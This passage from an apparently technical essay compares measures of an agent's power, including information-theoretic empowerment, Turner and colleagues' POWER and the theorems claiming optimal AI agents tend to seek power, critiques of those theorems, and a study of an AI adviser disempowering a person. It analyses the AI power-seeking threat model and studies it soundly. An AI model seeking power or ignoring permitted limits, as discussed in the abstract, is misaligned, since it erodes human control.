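The method is exact in the limit, but each round goes through every possible action sequence. Three actions over ten steps already give 59,049 sequences, so the method suits small worlds.

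### Capacity and skill

An agent that gets better at using the same actions in the same world can raise its effective empowerment, the mutual information under its actual policy, but the capacity of each state does not change.

Suppose someone repairs the lock so that the right code always works. The capacity is then 1 bit, because the agent could open the door or leave it shut. An agent that doesn't know the code and types at random opens the door once in a thousand tries. Its effective empowerment is 0.011 bits, about 1% of the capacity. An agent that has learned the code and opens the door on half its visits has an effective empowerment of 1 bit.

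Random moves did much better in the corridor, where they used 2.20 of 2.32 bits. Almost any sequence of moves there leads somewhere useful, so a high score is weak evidence of skill. At the door, only one action in a thousand matters, so an agent is very unlikely to use much of the capacity without some knowledge. A low score is harder to interpret, because an agent that knows the code and always opens the door scores zero, as does the one that always goes to the cheese.

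The capacity of 1 bit takes the state of the world, including the code, as given. A researcher can instead include some of the agent's ignorance in the calculation. Suppose the code changes between visits and the agent has no information about it. Every code then has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of working, so no choice the agent makes has a predictable effect, and capacity is zero. If the agent knows the first two digits, ten codes remain, each with a 1-in-10 chance, and capacity is 0.055 bits. If it knows the whole code, capacity is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues call such partial knowledge a *context* and report that, on average, a more informative context never lowers empowerment. Empowerment at the same door can therefore be 0 or 1 bit depending on what the agent is assumed to know, so that assumption needs to be stated with any published figure.

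### POWER

Empowerment counts results regardless of their value. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they include those goals in the formula. They wanted to test the claim that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A goal is a *reward function* R, which gives every state a number. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V*(s) is the highest total reward, after discounting, that an agent with goal R could expect starting from s. Given a probability distribution D over goals,

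POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over D of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, POWER is 2/3, because the larger of two draws averages 2/3. If it must return immediately after each visit to the second state, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), or 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

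In the corridor, a very patient agent has a POWER of 5/6 in every cell, since it can always walk to the best of the five cells and stay there. A very impatient agent cares only about the next cell, so its POWER is 2/3 at either end and 3/4 elsewhere. Turner and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, two states that can reach each other in one step differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ. Walls therefore make little difference to a patient agent's POWER, but going through a door that locks behind it could change its POWER a lot, because it can't go back.

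An action seeks POWER if it leads to states with more POWER, but such an action is not always optimal. In one example, an action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and an alternative leads to one with 2/3, but the alternative is optimal for two-thirds of the goals. This can happen because POWER averages the reward an agent could get across goals, so large gains on a few goals can outweigh small losses on many.

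The definition assumes an agent that always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, two of the five possible final states lie behind actions so rare that the agent would almost never find them. With uniformly distributed rewards, a very patient agent that knows nothing and acts at random gets 1/2 on average. It gets 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three easy states, and 5/6 once it knows everything. This version depends on skill, as effective empowerment does, but a skilled agent with one fixed goal still scores well on it, because the calculation covers what the agent would do under other goals, even if it never has them.

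### Equal empowerment with unequal control

Turner and colleagues also argue that empowerment can miss differences in control. For example, in two small worlds, an agent first moves to one of two middle states and then to one of two final states, where it stays. In the first world, each middle state leads to only one final state. In the second, the agent can reach either final state from either middle state.

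In both worlds the agent has two possible observations at every horizon, so its empowerment is always 1 bit. But the second world gives it more control over the whole trajectory, because it can choose the middle and final states independently. If the rewards are on the left middle state and the right final state, the agent can collect both in the second world but only one in the first.

POWER does reflect the difference. With uniform rewards and γ = 1/2, the starting state has a POWER of 0.62 in the first world and 0.67 in the second. The gap disappears as γ approaches 1, because the agent's brief stop in the middle then has little effect on POWER.

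Turner and colleagues also object to empowerment's horizon, n, because the choice of n is arbitrary. In one of their examples, empowerment keeps changing depending on whether n is odd or even, so it never converges as n grows.

The counterexample applies to empowerment that uses only the final observation. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that one could adjust empowerment, perhaps by measuring the channel capacity from actions to whole trajectories. That gives 1 bit in the first small world above, which has two possible paths, and 2 bits in the second, which has four. Turner and colleagues still prefer POWER for Markov decision processes because its definition already uses the best value an agent can obtain. The counterexample is a good reason to consider paths before choosing an end-point measure, but it doesn't settle whether a measure should include goals.

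### Who chooses the goals

Computing POWER requires a distribution over goals, and Turner and colleagues point out that the choice of distribution can reverse the ranking of two states. For example, if the distribution puts all the reward in a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state.

Critics have used this point against the theorems built on POWER. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how much such theorems can tell us about whether AI may soon pose an existential threat. Tarsney asks a related question in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, summarises their shared objection that the conclusion that power-seeking is typical across goals comes from the distribution of goals the theorems assume.

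The best reply is a theorem by Turner and colleagues. Suppose the futures open from a richer state include a copy of those open from a poorer one. Take any distribution over goals and rearrange which states get which rewards in every possible way. Turner and colleagues prove that the richer state has more POWER in at least as many of these rearrangements as the poorer state does. Their proof pairs each rearrangement in which the poorer state has more POWER with one in which the richer state does, by swapping the rewards of the matching states.

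For example, an agent in a dead end can only stay there, while an agent in a second state can stay or move to a neighbour and stay there. If only one of these three states has a reward, the dead end has more POWER when the reward is in the dead end, and the second state has more in the other two cases.

The theorem answers the objection that the ranking depends on one conveniently chosen distribution. It still counts every rearrangement equally, though Turner and colleagues accept that some may be likelier than others in practice. AI designers, for example, usually try to specify good rewards rather than random ones. The count also depends on how the analyst divides the world into states. Suppose each state includes a full record of past actions, and the agent always has the same number of actions, each with only one possible result. Every state then leads to an equally large tree of futures,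 and if rewards are independent and random, POWER is the same in every state. So the theorem supports a claim about goals picked without regard to which state is which. A researcher would need evidence about the likely goals of a particular person or AI system to claim that it has more power in one state than in another.

### Variety with a constraint

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that several measures of this kind are variations on one idea, in which an agent keeps its future as varied as it can, subject to some constraint. We can write the mutual information in empowerment in two ways:

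I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A) = H(A) − H(A | O)

In the first, the agent should have varied observations, but its actions should make them predictable. In the second, it should act in varied ways, but someone who saw the results should be able to work out what it did. In both, the entropy measures the range of options, and the subtraction leaves only those the agent controls.

Kiefer takes the link to causal entropic forces, the subject of Wissner-Gross and Freer's letter, from a 2024 paper by Tiomkin, Nemenman, Polani and Tishby. They generalised empowerment by varying how long the agent acts, how long the researcher observes, and how much time separates the two. If the agent acts only at the first step, the result is a controlled, or "kicked", version of the causal entropic force.

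Kappen objected that plain path entropy is the same in every state if the noise is the same in every state. The kick matters because its effect can still differ between states. A small kick changes the later position of an upright pole much more than that of a hanging one, so noisy observations reveal more about the kick when the pole is upright, even if the noise is the same in both positions. A measure of control can therefore distinguish the two positions where a measure of plain variety may not. Kappen's objection still applies to the letter's original formula, which subtracts nothing from the path entropy.

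Kiefer's main comparison is with *active inference*, a theory in which agents choose actions that lead to the observations they prefer and reduce their uncertainty about the world. The agents score each plan by adding its *risk* (how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones) and its *ambiguity* (how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the true state). Kiefer cites an earlier claim by Friston and colleagues that empowerment is the special case in which all plans are equally risky, meaning that an agent without preferences seeks only control.

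The maximum occupancy principle is harder to fit in because it seems to reward variety without limit, but Kiefer argues that it has a hidden constraint. Its agents avoid death because the model treats death as a state with one action and no entropy. When a real body dies, it falls apart into its surroundings, which raises entropy, so an agent that wanted entropy of every kind should find death attractive. The simulated agents stay alive because the modeller divides the world into the agent's actions and everything else.

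That is a fair criticism of any claim that entropy alone explains purposeful behaviour. It also applies to Kiefer's unification, since the constraints differ between measures and account for much of what each one explains. Anyone choosing a measure still has to decide which variety to count and which to subtract.

### Four requirements for a measure of power

Oberman needs a measure of power for a practical reason. He studies an AI system that can only give advice, to a person who follows it some fraction ε of the time and otherwise acts as they would have anyway. To say how much power the person loses as ε grows, he sets four requirements:

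- The measure shouldn't depend on a distribution over goals, since the person has particular goals.
- It should track the ability to make outcomes different, and give no credit for outcomes that happen to be good anyway.
- It should give the adviser zero power when the advice has no effect, and the power of someone acting directly when the person always obeys.
- It should allow a subtraction that yields a single figure for what the person has lost.

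Besides POWER and empowerment, Oberman considers a *dominance order*. One situation dominates another if it offers at least as much value under every possible goal. This avoids any choice of goals, but it often leaves two situations unranked. In the corridor, an agent that wants to be in a particular cell is best off starting there, so no cell dominates any other.

| Requirement | POWER | Empowerment | Dominance order |
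|---|---|---|---|
| No distribution over goals | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Ability to steer, not luck | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correct at zero and full influence | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated separately |
| A single figure for the loss | Not rated | Fails | Fails, because it can't compare many pairs |

POWER fails the luck requirement because a state can have high POWER if rewards arrive there whatever the agent does. It seems to fail the third requirement for the same reason, since an agent stuck in a dead end controls nothing but has a POWER of 1/2 under uniform rewards.

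Empowerment does better there. Suppose a person chooses between two tasks each round, a hard one that they value and an easy one that they don't. Without advice, they always choose the hard task. The adviser can recommend either. The adviser has 0 bits of control over what the person does if they never follow advice, 0.055 bits if they follow it 10% of the time, 0.32 bits if they follow it 50% of the time, and 1 bit if they always follow it. These figures match those for the door, because in both cases one option always has the same result and the other works only some of the time.

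But the bits don't measure how much the person loses. If the hard task is worth 1 and the easy one 0, the person loses ε per round on average when an adviser always recommends the easy one. If the person didn't care which task they did, the adviser would have the same number of bits and the person would lose nothing, so empowerment fails Oberman's last requirement.

Oberman's own measure of a person's power is the value they can guarantee for each possible goal, whatever the adviser says. In the example, they can guarantee 1 − ε per round for their actual goal. If the adviser always recommends the hard task, they get the full value of 1, but they can still guarantee only 1 − ε because the rest depends on the adviser's goodwill. Oberman proves that if the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, relying more on the adviser never raises the guarantee under any goal. The dominance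 order can rank the two levels of reliance here because the person is the same in both. But to express the loss as a single number, he has to use the goal the person started with.

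## Deciding what counts as a different future

All these measures, with or without goals, start from a list of possible states that someone has to write. The corridor has five states only because we described it by the agent's cell number. Describing the same corridor differently can multiply the score by fifteen.

### A notebook in the corridor

If the agent has a notebook with room for ten decimal digits and can write any number in it during its two steps, the notebook can end up with 10¹⁰ different contents. That adds log2 10¹⁰, or 33.2 bits, to the agent's capacity, because it can choose what to write independently of where it moves. An agent that starts in the middle now has a capacity of 35.5 bits, of which only 2.32 come from moving.

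Each digit in the notebook adds 3.32 bits, more than the whole corridor does. An agent stuck at the end of the corridor with an eleven-digit notebook has 38.1 bits, so it outranks an agent in the middle with ten digits. An agent's rank would therefore depend mainly on the size of its notebook.

If the agent carries the notebook, the same 33.2 bits are available in every cell, so the comparison between cells still holds. But suppose we chain the notebook to a desk in cell 1, and writing a number takes one step. An agent starting in cell 1 can write a number and then stay or move right, which gives about 20 billion results, or 34.2 bits. An agent in cell 3 needs both its steps to reach the desk and still has only 2.32 bits, so cell 1, a dead end, now ranks as the most open cell in the corridor.

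The notebook could also record each move automatically. The nine possible sequences of moves would then leave nine different records wherever the agent started, so every cell would have an empowerment of log2 9, or 3.17 bits, and the walls would no longer affect it. Salge and colleagues describe the general case, in which an agent that senses every action it has taken has the same empowerment in every state. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods who had to enter the Trojan War through weaker stand-ins. An agent with unlimited senses or powers has no reason to prefer one state to another, so a map of empowerment is useful only if both are limited. How strict the limits should be was still an open question when they wrote.

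| What counts as a different result | From cell 1 | From cell 3 | From cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's cell | 1.58 bits | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Whether the agent is touching a wall | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| The cell and a record of every move | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| The cell and a notebook that the agent carries | 34.8 bits | 35.5 bits | 34.8 bits |
| The cell and a notebook chained in cell 1 | 34.2 bits | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits |

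### World states or observations

The list of reachable futures can describe the world itself or only what the agent's sensors detect. Klyubin and colleagues compared the two using a grid with a box in the middle. At each of five steps, the agent could move in one of four directions or stay put. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense where the box was.

When the box was fixed, cells near it had lower empowerment because the box blocked the way, whether or not the agent could sense it. When the agent could push the box, its pushes had the same effects on the world whether or not it could sense the box, but its empowerment differed. If it couldn't sense the box, empowerment was the same in every cell, as if there were no box. Empowerment was higher near the box when the agent could sense it, because two routes to the same cell could leave the box in different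 places.

Whether to distinguish futures by the agent's observations or by the states of the world depends on what the measure is for. Observations make sense if it is supposed to guide the agent's own decisions, since the agent can't act on results it never detects. Judging what the agent could do to other people requires states of the world, because an agent that can't sense a box can still push it onto someone's foot.

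### Which variables to include

*Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) defines a state as one combination of values for the properties of the environment, including those of the agent. This kind of definition is common, but the analyst still has to decide which properties to list. A single property with no upper limit makes the number of states infinite.

One could try choosing the variables that give the most empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues did something similar with sensors. Their agent lived on an endless grid around a source of a marker substance that thinned out with distance. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection, to adjust the number and positions of the agent's sensors. The results were sensible. At moderate distances the sensors formed a blob around the source, which located it in two dimensions. Further away they formed a strip,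 which gave only a heading.

These results, however, required a small penalty on the agent for each sensor. An extra variable can never lower channel capacity, so maximizing capacity alone gives no reason to leave any variable out. The analyst can add a penalty, but its size then helps determine which variables are kept.

### Continuous quantities

A robot's position, speed and angle are continuous, so the analyst also has to decide how finely to divide them. Garcia treats states as discrete, arguing that any digital agent has to round its measurements. That is reasonable for his purpose of designing an agent that doesn't know part of its own goal, but a count of states depends on how much the agent rounds.

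Entropy does have a continuous version,

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log2 p(x) dx

where p(x) is now a probability density, or probability per unit of x. Because of those units, the result depends on how we measure x. Replace the five cells with a hall five metres long, and suppose the agent is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The entropy is log2 5, or 2.32 bits, if we measure in metres. In centimetres it is log2 500, or 8.97 bits, and in kilometres it is −7.64 bits.

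A change of units adds the same amount to every entropy, so it doesn't affect rankings. A change of coordinates can. Suppose one robot's speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 metre per second, and another's anything from 4 to 5. Both speeds have an entropy of 0 bits. If each robot weighs two kilograms, its kinetic energy in joules is the square of its speed, and the entropies of the energies are −0.44 and 3.17 bits. For any one-to-one change of coordinates Y = g(X),

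h(Y) = h(X) + the average of log2 |g′(X)|

where g′ is the rate at which the new coordinate changes with the old one. Path entropy has the same weakness. Kappen found no entropic force when the noise is the same in every state, but noise that is even in one coordinate can be uneven in another. A change of coordinates could therefore create a force where there was none.

Unlike plain entropy, mutual information doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. It is h(S) − h(S | A), and a change of coordinates adds the same term to both entropies, so the term cancels. An agent has the same number of bits of control over its position whether that position is measured in metres or centimetres. This is a strong reason to prefer empowerment to plain entropy in continuous worlds.

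Without noise or finite resolution, however, a continuous channel has unlimited capacity. Instead of using a notebook, an agent in the five-metre hall could record a ten-digit number by standing in one of ten billion places, each half a nanometre wide. With perfect control and perfect sensors, it could record as many digits as it liked. Salge and colleagues point out that a deterministic computer simulation has no natural level of noise either. Almost every sequence of actions may produce a slightly different result, in which case empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of sequences, a value they call meaningless.

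They therefore add noise, and they also limit the size of the agent's actions, since big enough actions would stand out from any noise. For a single action with Gaussian noise, the capacity is

C = ½ log2 (1 + P/N)

where P is the largest average squared size of the action and N is the variance of the noise. If P is 100 times N, the capacity is 3.33 bits. If the typical size of the noise falls to a tenth of what it was, the capacity rises to 6.64 bits. The analyst who sets the noise is choosing a resolution, just as we did when we divided the corridor into cells. Salge and colleagues admit that they limit the squared size only because it makes the mathematics tractable, and that other limits would probably suit real robots better.

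Another remedy is to divide the line into bins, but the bin edges can create false differences. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves 0.2 at a time along a line while the analyst rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2. The agent therefore seems to have 1 bit of control at 1.5 and none at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere. Some analysts vary the bin widths so that each bin contains about the same number of observations. Salge and colleagues advise them to use one set of bins for the whole world, because scores from different sets aren't comparable.

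### Rules for merging states

*Coarse-graining* means grouping detailed states into fewer classes and counting only the classes. The simplest rule is to merge whatever the agent's sensors can't tell apart. If the agent in the last example really perceives only whole numbers, its extra control at 1.5 is real, at least from its own point of view. This rule works well only if the sensors pick out the differences that matter. A camera can register millions of images that differ only in the lighting, so an agent that can wave a torch around would score highly. A sharper camera could raise its score further without changing anything it can do to the world.

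In early work on Fractal AI, a family of planning algorithms, two futures counted as one if they ended less than a minimum distance apart. This rule needs a common scale for unlike quantities, such as metres and degrees, and the count can depend on which future we consider first. Suppose three futures end at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 metres, and the minimum distance is 1 metre. If we start with the future at 0, we discard the one at 0.6 and keep the one at 1.2, which leaves two. If we start with the one at 0.6, we discard both of the others, which leaves one. Distance is also a poor guide to consequences. Moving a bolt two centimetres can lock someone in a room, while moving a chair two metres may change nothing important.

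Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, propose grouping states by what can be predicted from them. The analyst first chooses the quantities to observe, then puts two histories in the same class if they give the same probabilities for everything those quantities might do in future. They show that these are the coarsest classes that keep all of the past's information about the future of those quantities.

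If we observe only whether the locked door is open, the 999 wrong codes form one class. But if the keypad jams after three wrong codes, what can happen next depends on how many attempts have failed, so we have to split "shut" into several classes. Physicists also split and merge states. A magnet's response to a field depends on its past exposure to fields, so they include its magnetisation in the description and no longer need to track that history. In some liquid crystals the molecules are rods with identical ends, so physicists treat opposite directions as the same.

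Describing a system by its large-scale quantities can take far fewer bits than describing its molecules. Shalizi and Moore consider a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure. A full description of its molecules takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. The only large-scale quantity that still varies is its internal energy, which has an entropy of 33.3 bits. About 87% of those bits help to predict the energy a millisecond later, while only about 50% of the bits describing the molecules help to predict their state a nanosecond later.

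In the corridor, if we observe only the agent's cell and the agent never reads its notebook, the digits predict nothing, so they don't count, which leaves 2.32 bits. If the agent acts on its notes, the digits count to the extent that they lead to different moves. If we choose to observe the page, all ten billion entries count, because the digits on it now predict the digits on it later. Shalizi and Moore accept that their rule depends on what we choose to observe, writing that "Nature has no preferred questions". The rule also requires the probabilities to be exactly equal. In practice an analyst would usually have to allow some tolerance, which brings back a minimum distance, this time between predictions.

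The analyst can instead merge states that make no difference to any goal on some list. If no goal involves the digits, the notebook adds nothing to the count. If one goal is to have a particular phone number written down, the notebook has two classes, the right number and everything else. If every number is required by some goal, the count includes all 33.2 bits again. This rule ties the count to what matters, but it requires a list of goals, which these measures were supposed to make unnecessary, and it ignores differences that matter only to unlisted goals. POWER, which does include goals, still depends on the list of states. If every combination of cell and number has its own random reward, a very patient agent's POWER rises from 5/6 to almost 1.

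### Freedom as a number of options

Economists and philosophers ran into the same problem when they tried to compare how much freedom different sets of options give a person. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms:

- All sets with one option give equal freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- A set of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
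- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

They proved that only one ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks sets by the number of options they contain. For example, a train alone and a blue car alone give equal freedom. If a red car is added to each, the train and red car must give the same freedom as the two cars. Further substitutions show that all pairs give equal freedom, and the same argument works for larger sets. Since two options give more freedom than one, adding the same option to both sides shows that three give more than two, and so on.

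In a deterministic world, empowerment gives this ranking too, because log2 N rises with N. Pattanaik and Xu called the principle "naive" and, as van Hees (2004) explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, regarded their theorem as a kind of impossibility result. Someone who can choose between a train and a red car clearly has more choice than someone who can choose only the colour of a car. Others tell the same puzzle with a red bus and a blue bus.

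Pattanaik and Xu blamed the third axiom. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, tested this by weakening the axioms. If two options need only be at least as good as one, the only new possibility is a ranking in which all sets are equal. If the third axiom applies to adding options but not to removing them, the new possibilities are counts with a cap, beyond which extra options don't matter. The ranking still depends only on the number of options. Foster concludes that the key assumption is the first axiom, that all single options are equal. An analyst who counts each number in the notebook as one future and each cell as one future makes the same assumption.

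### Measuring how different the options are

Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups. Their method handles the two cars and might seem to handle a web page that describes one situation in several wordings. But it treats all differences between groups as equal. Van Hees objects that choosing between a blue train and a red bus would then give as much freedom as choosing between a blue train and a glass of red wine.

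Other proposals use the spread of the options. Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert represented options as points in space and measured the region they enclose, and Eckehard Rosenbaum used the distance between the two options furthest apart. Van Hees tests both measures on freedom of speech. Both assign people who may express only the most extreme left-wing and right-wing opinions as much freedom as people who may also express many of the opinions in between. Klemisch-Ahlert accepted this result, arguing that the extremes mainly determine freedom of speech.

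Van Hees tried to repair the third axiom instead. In his version, if two sets give equal freedom and we add the same option to both, the set that was further from the new option comes out ahead. If one set was already ahead, it stays ahead unless the new option is closer to it than to the other set. This requires a distance between an option and a whole set, and the usual choice is the distance to the nearest member. Cells 1 to 4 of the corridor are enough to produce a contradiction:

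1. Cell 1 alone and cell 4 alone give equal freedom.
2. Add cell 3 to both. It is further from cell 1, so {1, 3} beats {3, 4}.
3. Add cell 2 to both. It is one cell from the nearest member of each, so {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}.
4. Start again from step 1, but add cell 2 first and then cell 3. By the same reasoning, {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3}.

Van Hees proves similar results for the distance to the furthest member and for a mixture of the two. Adding up the distances to all members avoids the contradiction, but it overvalues near-copies of existing options. If a person already has options at 0 and 2 on a line, an option at −0.01 has a total distance of 2.02 from them, while one at 1 has a total of 2. The near-copy would therefore add more freedom than the option halfway between. When van Hees adds an axiom to prevent this, the contradictions return.

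He doesn't conclude that diversity is impossible to measure, and he recommends the work of Nehring and Puppe, who start from the attributes of the options. In a simple version, each attribute has a weight, and a set's score is the total weight of the attributes found in at least one of its options. If "car" and "train" each weigh 1 and each colour weighs 0.1, a blue car and a red car score 1.2, while a blue train and a red car score 2.2. This gives the right answer for the cars, but only because someone decided that colour matters a tenth as much as the type of vehicle. The philosopher Ian Carter rejects the whole approach, arguing that the diversity of a person's options doesn't affect how free that person is.

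### Options for preferences one may come to have

Amartya Sen argued that the real flaw in Pattanaik and Xu's approach was that it ignored preferences. With a single known preference, though, the usual economic method values a set of options by the best one, so the others add nothing. In 1979 David Kreps explained that the others might still have value because people are often unsure what they will want later. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate who can't decide between teaching and civil engineering, and so has a reason to keep both options open even though she will take only one.

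This approach also handles the example of the cars. Suppose Jill is equally likely to want a train or a car tomorrow, and doesn't care about the colour. A choice between the train and the red car will certainly include what she wants, while a choice between the two cars will include it only half the time. This comparison requires specifying what Jill might want, but not measuring the distance between red and blue.

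Foster describes a cautious version that doesn't use probabilities. Like Oberman's dominance order, it compares sets by comparing their best options under each preference the person might have. If the person might have any preference at all, the rule shows only that a set gives at least as much freedom as any of its subsets.

Kenneth Arrow assigned probabilities to the possible preferences and averaged the value of the best option over them, much as POWER does over goals. But Foster notes that if every possible preference ordering is equally likely, Arrow's method can reduce to counting options, as Pattanaik and Xu's ranking does. Trying to stay neutral by treating all preferences alike can therefore bring back the problem with the two cars.

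A count of futures therefore depends on value judgements, even if it is defined without goals. The analyst makes these judgements when writing the list of states, by deciding which differences matter and giving each one equal weight. The count can still be useful if the analyst publishes the list, fixes it before comparing agents, and checks whether other reasonable lists would change the ranking.

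Some comparisons hold however we merge the states on a list. If a second agent can reliably bring about everything the first can, its capacity is at least as high under any grouping. An agent in cell 3 can reach every cell it could reach from cell 1, so its capacity is never lower in cell 3, though the two are equal when the agent feels only the walls. Cells 1 and 5 each allow the agent to reach cells that the other doesn't, so their comparison can depend on the grouping. If we merged cells 4 and 5, an agent would have three possible results from cell 1 but only two from cell 5. The guarantee doesn't cover variables missing from the list, which is why including the notebook on the desk could put cell 1 ahead of cell 3.

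## Setting the horizon, the boundary and the available actions

After listing the states, a researcher must still decide what it means to say that an agent "could" bring one about. It may mean that reaching the state is physically possible for the agent, that the agent knows how to reach it, that the agent has enough time and energy to do so, that the people in charge allow it, or that the agent is likely to reach it given what it wants. Depending on the meaning chosen, the same agent in the same place can score anything from zero to the maximum.

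### A door with 32 rooms behind it

Suppose the keypad on the locked door now has 100 possible codes, only one of which opens it, and there are 32 rooms behind the door. The agent may type one code and then pick a room. We record only where it ends up.

If the agent knows the code, it can finish in any of the 32 rooms, or stay outside by typing a wrong code. That makes 33 end states and a capacity of log2 33, or 5.04 bits.

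If every code seems equally likely to the agent, whatever it types works one time in a hundred, and its choice of room matters only then. Engineers call this kind of connection an *erasure channel*. It either delivers a message intact or loses it, and the receiver can tell which has happened. Here the message is the agent's choice of room, X, and the output is its final location, S. Let p be the chance that the door opens. If we find the agent in a room, we know X exactly. If we find it outside, we have learned nothing about X, so all the original uncertainty H(X) remains. The mutual information is therefore

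I(X; S) = H(X) − (1 − p) H(X) = p H(X)

H(X) is largest when the agent picks all 32 rooms equally often, which gives log2 32 = 5 bits. The capacity is therefore 5p bits, or 0.05 bits for a single try.

If the agent has time to type 50 different codes, the door opens half the time and the capacity is 2.5 bits. With 100 tries the door is certain to open, so the capacity is 5 bits, or 5.04 if the agent may also choose to stay outside. That option adds nothing with 1 or 50 tries, because the agent already ends up outside so often. An agent with 100 tries knows no more at the start than an agent with one, but it has enough tries to be sure of finding the code.

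Permission and aims can lower the figure again. Suppose the owner gives the agent the code but allows it into only 16 of the rooms. It then has 17 permitted end states, or 4.09 bits. The agent can still enter the forbidden rooms, so it has 5.04 bits if it ignores the instruction. Those rooms should be counted when assessing the harm an agent could do, but not when assessing how useful an obedient agent could be.

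| What "could" means | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | The right code is one of the available actions | 5.04 |
| Within its knowledge | Every code seems equally likely, one try | 0.05 |
| Within its budget | The same ignorance, 50 tries | 2.50 |
| Permitted | It knows the code and may enter 16 rooms | 4.09 |
| Likely given its aims | It knows the code and always goes to the same room | 0 |

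### What the agent believes it can do

Wilson and colleagues distinguish *objective empowerment*, the channel capacity calculated from the true chances of each result, from *subjective empowerment*, which is calculated from the agent's beliefs about those chances. Both depend on what they call the *free choice assumption*, that the agent may use any distribution over its actions, whatever its goals. Without this assumption, the measure is actual empowerment rather than potential empowerment, and the agent that always goes to the same room scores zero.

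At the door, an agent that considers every code equally likely has a subjective empowerment of 0.05 bits, while a researcher who knows the code calculates an objective empowerment of 5.04 bits. If the code is 37 and the agent is certain it is 52, both values are 5.04 bits. The subjective value is high because the agent expects to be able to reach any room, and the objective value is high because it is physically able to type 37. But if the agent acts on its belief, it will stay outside every time. Wilson and colleagues call what an agent can actually do, given its errors and goals, its *true empowerment*, and they say they have no way to calculate it.

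To test whether exploring raises empowerment, they calculated subjective empowerment under the free choice assumption for their maze with the cheese, the shock and the cue. They set the agent's beliefs by hand to match the maze's actual probabilities, gave it a preference for cheese, and let it plan only one step ahead. Exploring did raise empowerment in this maze, where the cue gave the agent 1 bit of information about the hidden state and so raised capacity from 1 to 1.58 bits. They conclude that an agent built to reduce its uncertainty doesn't need empowerment as a separate goal.

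This result is minor because objective and subjective empowerment were equal by design in this maze. The "true chances" also average over the two places where the cheese might be. A researcher who knew the cheese's location would calculate 1.58 bits from the start, since left, right and the cue would already have three different results. As with the code, objective empowerment depends on whether we treat the hidden fact as part of the state or as random.

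Empowerment also depended on which observations were counted. A standard software version of the maze combines the agent's position, its reward and the cue into 24 possible observations. Each action then has distinguishable results, so empowerment is at its maximum from the first step. Wilson and colleagues built a simpler maze to avoid this, and suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about.

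They label the scores of 0, 1 and 1.58 bits as low, intermediate and high agency. They argue that the higher an AI system's agency, the more its overseers should rely on shaping its preferences instead of constraining it from outside. But one agent can get all three scores in different parts of the maze, so the scores are a poor basis for classifying agents.

### How far ahead to look

The door also shows the effect of a short horizon. After one step, an agent that knows the code has opened the door but hasn't entered a room, so its location carries 0 bits. After two steps it has 5.04. In the corridor, the horizon changes which cells look different from one another:

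| Horizon | Cell 1 or 5 | Cell 2 or 4 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 bit | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits | 2.00 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 3 steps | 2.00 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 4 steps or more | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

With a one-step horizon, the agent can't benefit from anything beyond the neighbouring cells. Sometimes a short horizon is still informative about the wider world. Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high five-step empowerment in their maze tended to have a short average distance to all the other cells. Anthony and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a world with a box the agent could push, but the pattern didn't hold when the agent was too far away to reach the box within the horizon. The same would be true of any tool, so a crowbar ten steps away adds nothing to a nine-step measure, even if it could open many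 doors.

A long horizon can make all states look alike. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent with 100 steps can get from any cell to any other, so every cell has the same empowerment, log2 100 (6.64 bits), as Salge and colleagues point out. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) mapped empowerment in a small grid world at several horizons and found it mostly uniform at 32 steps.

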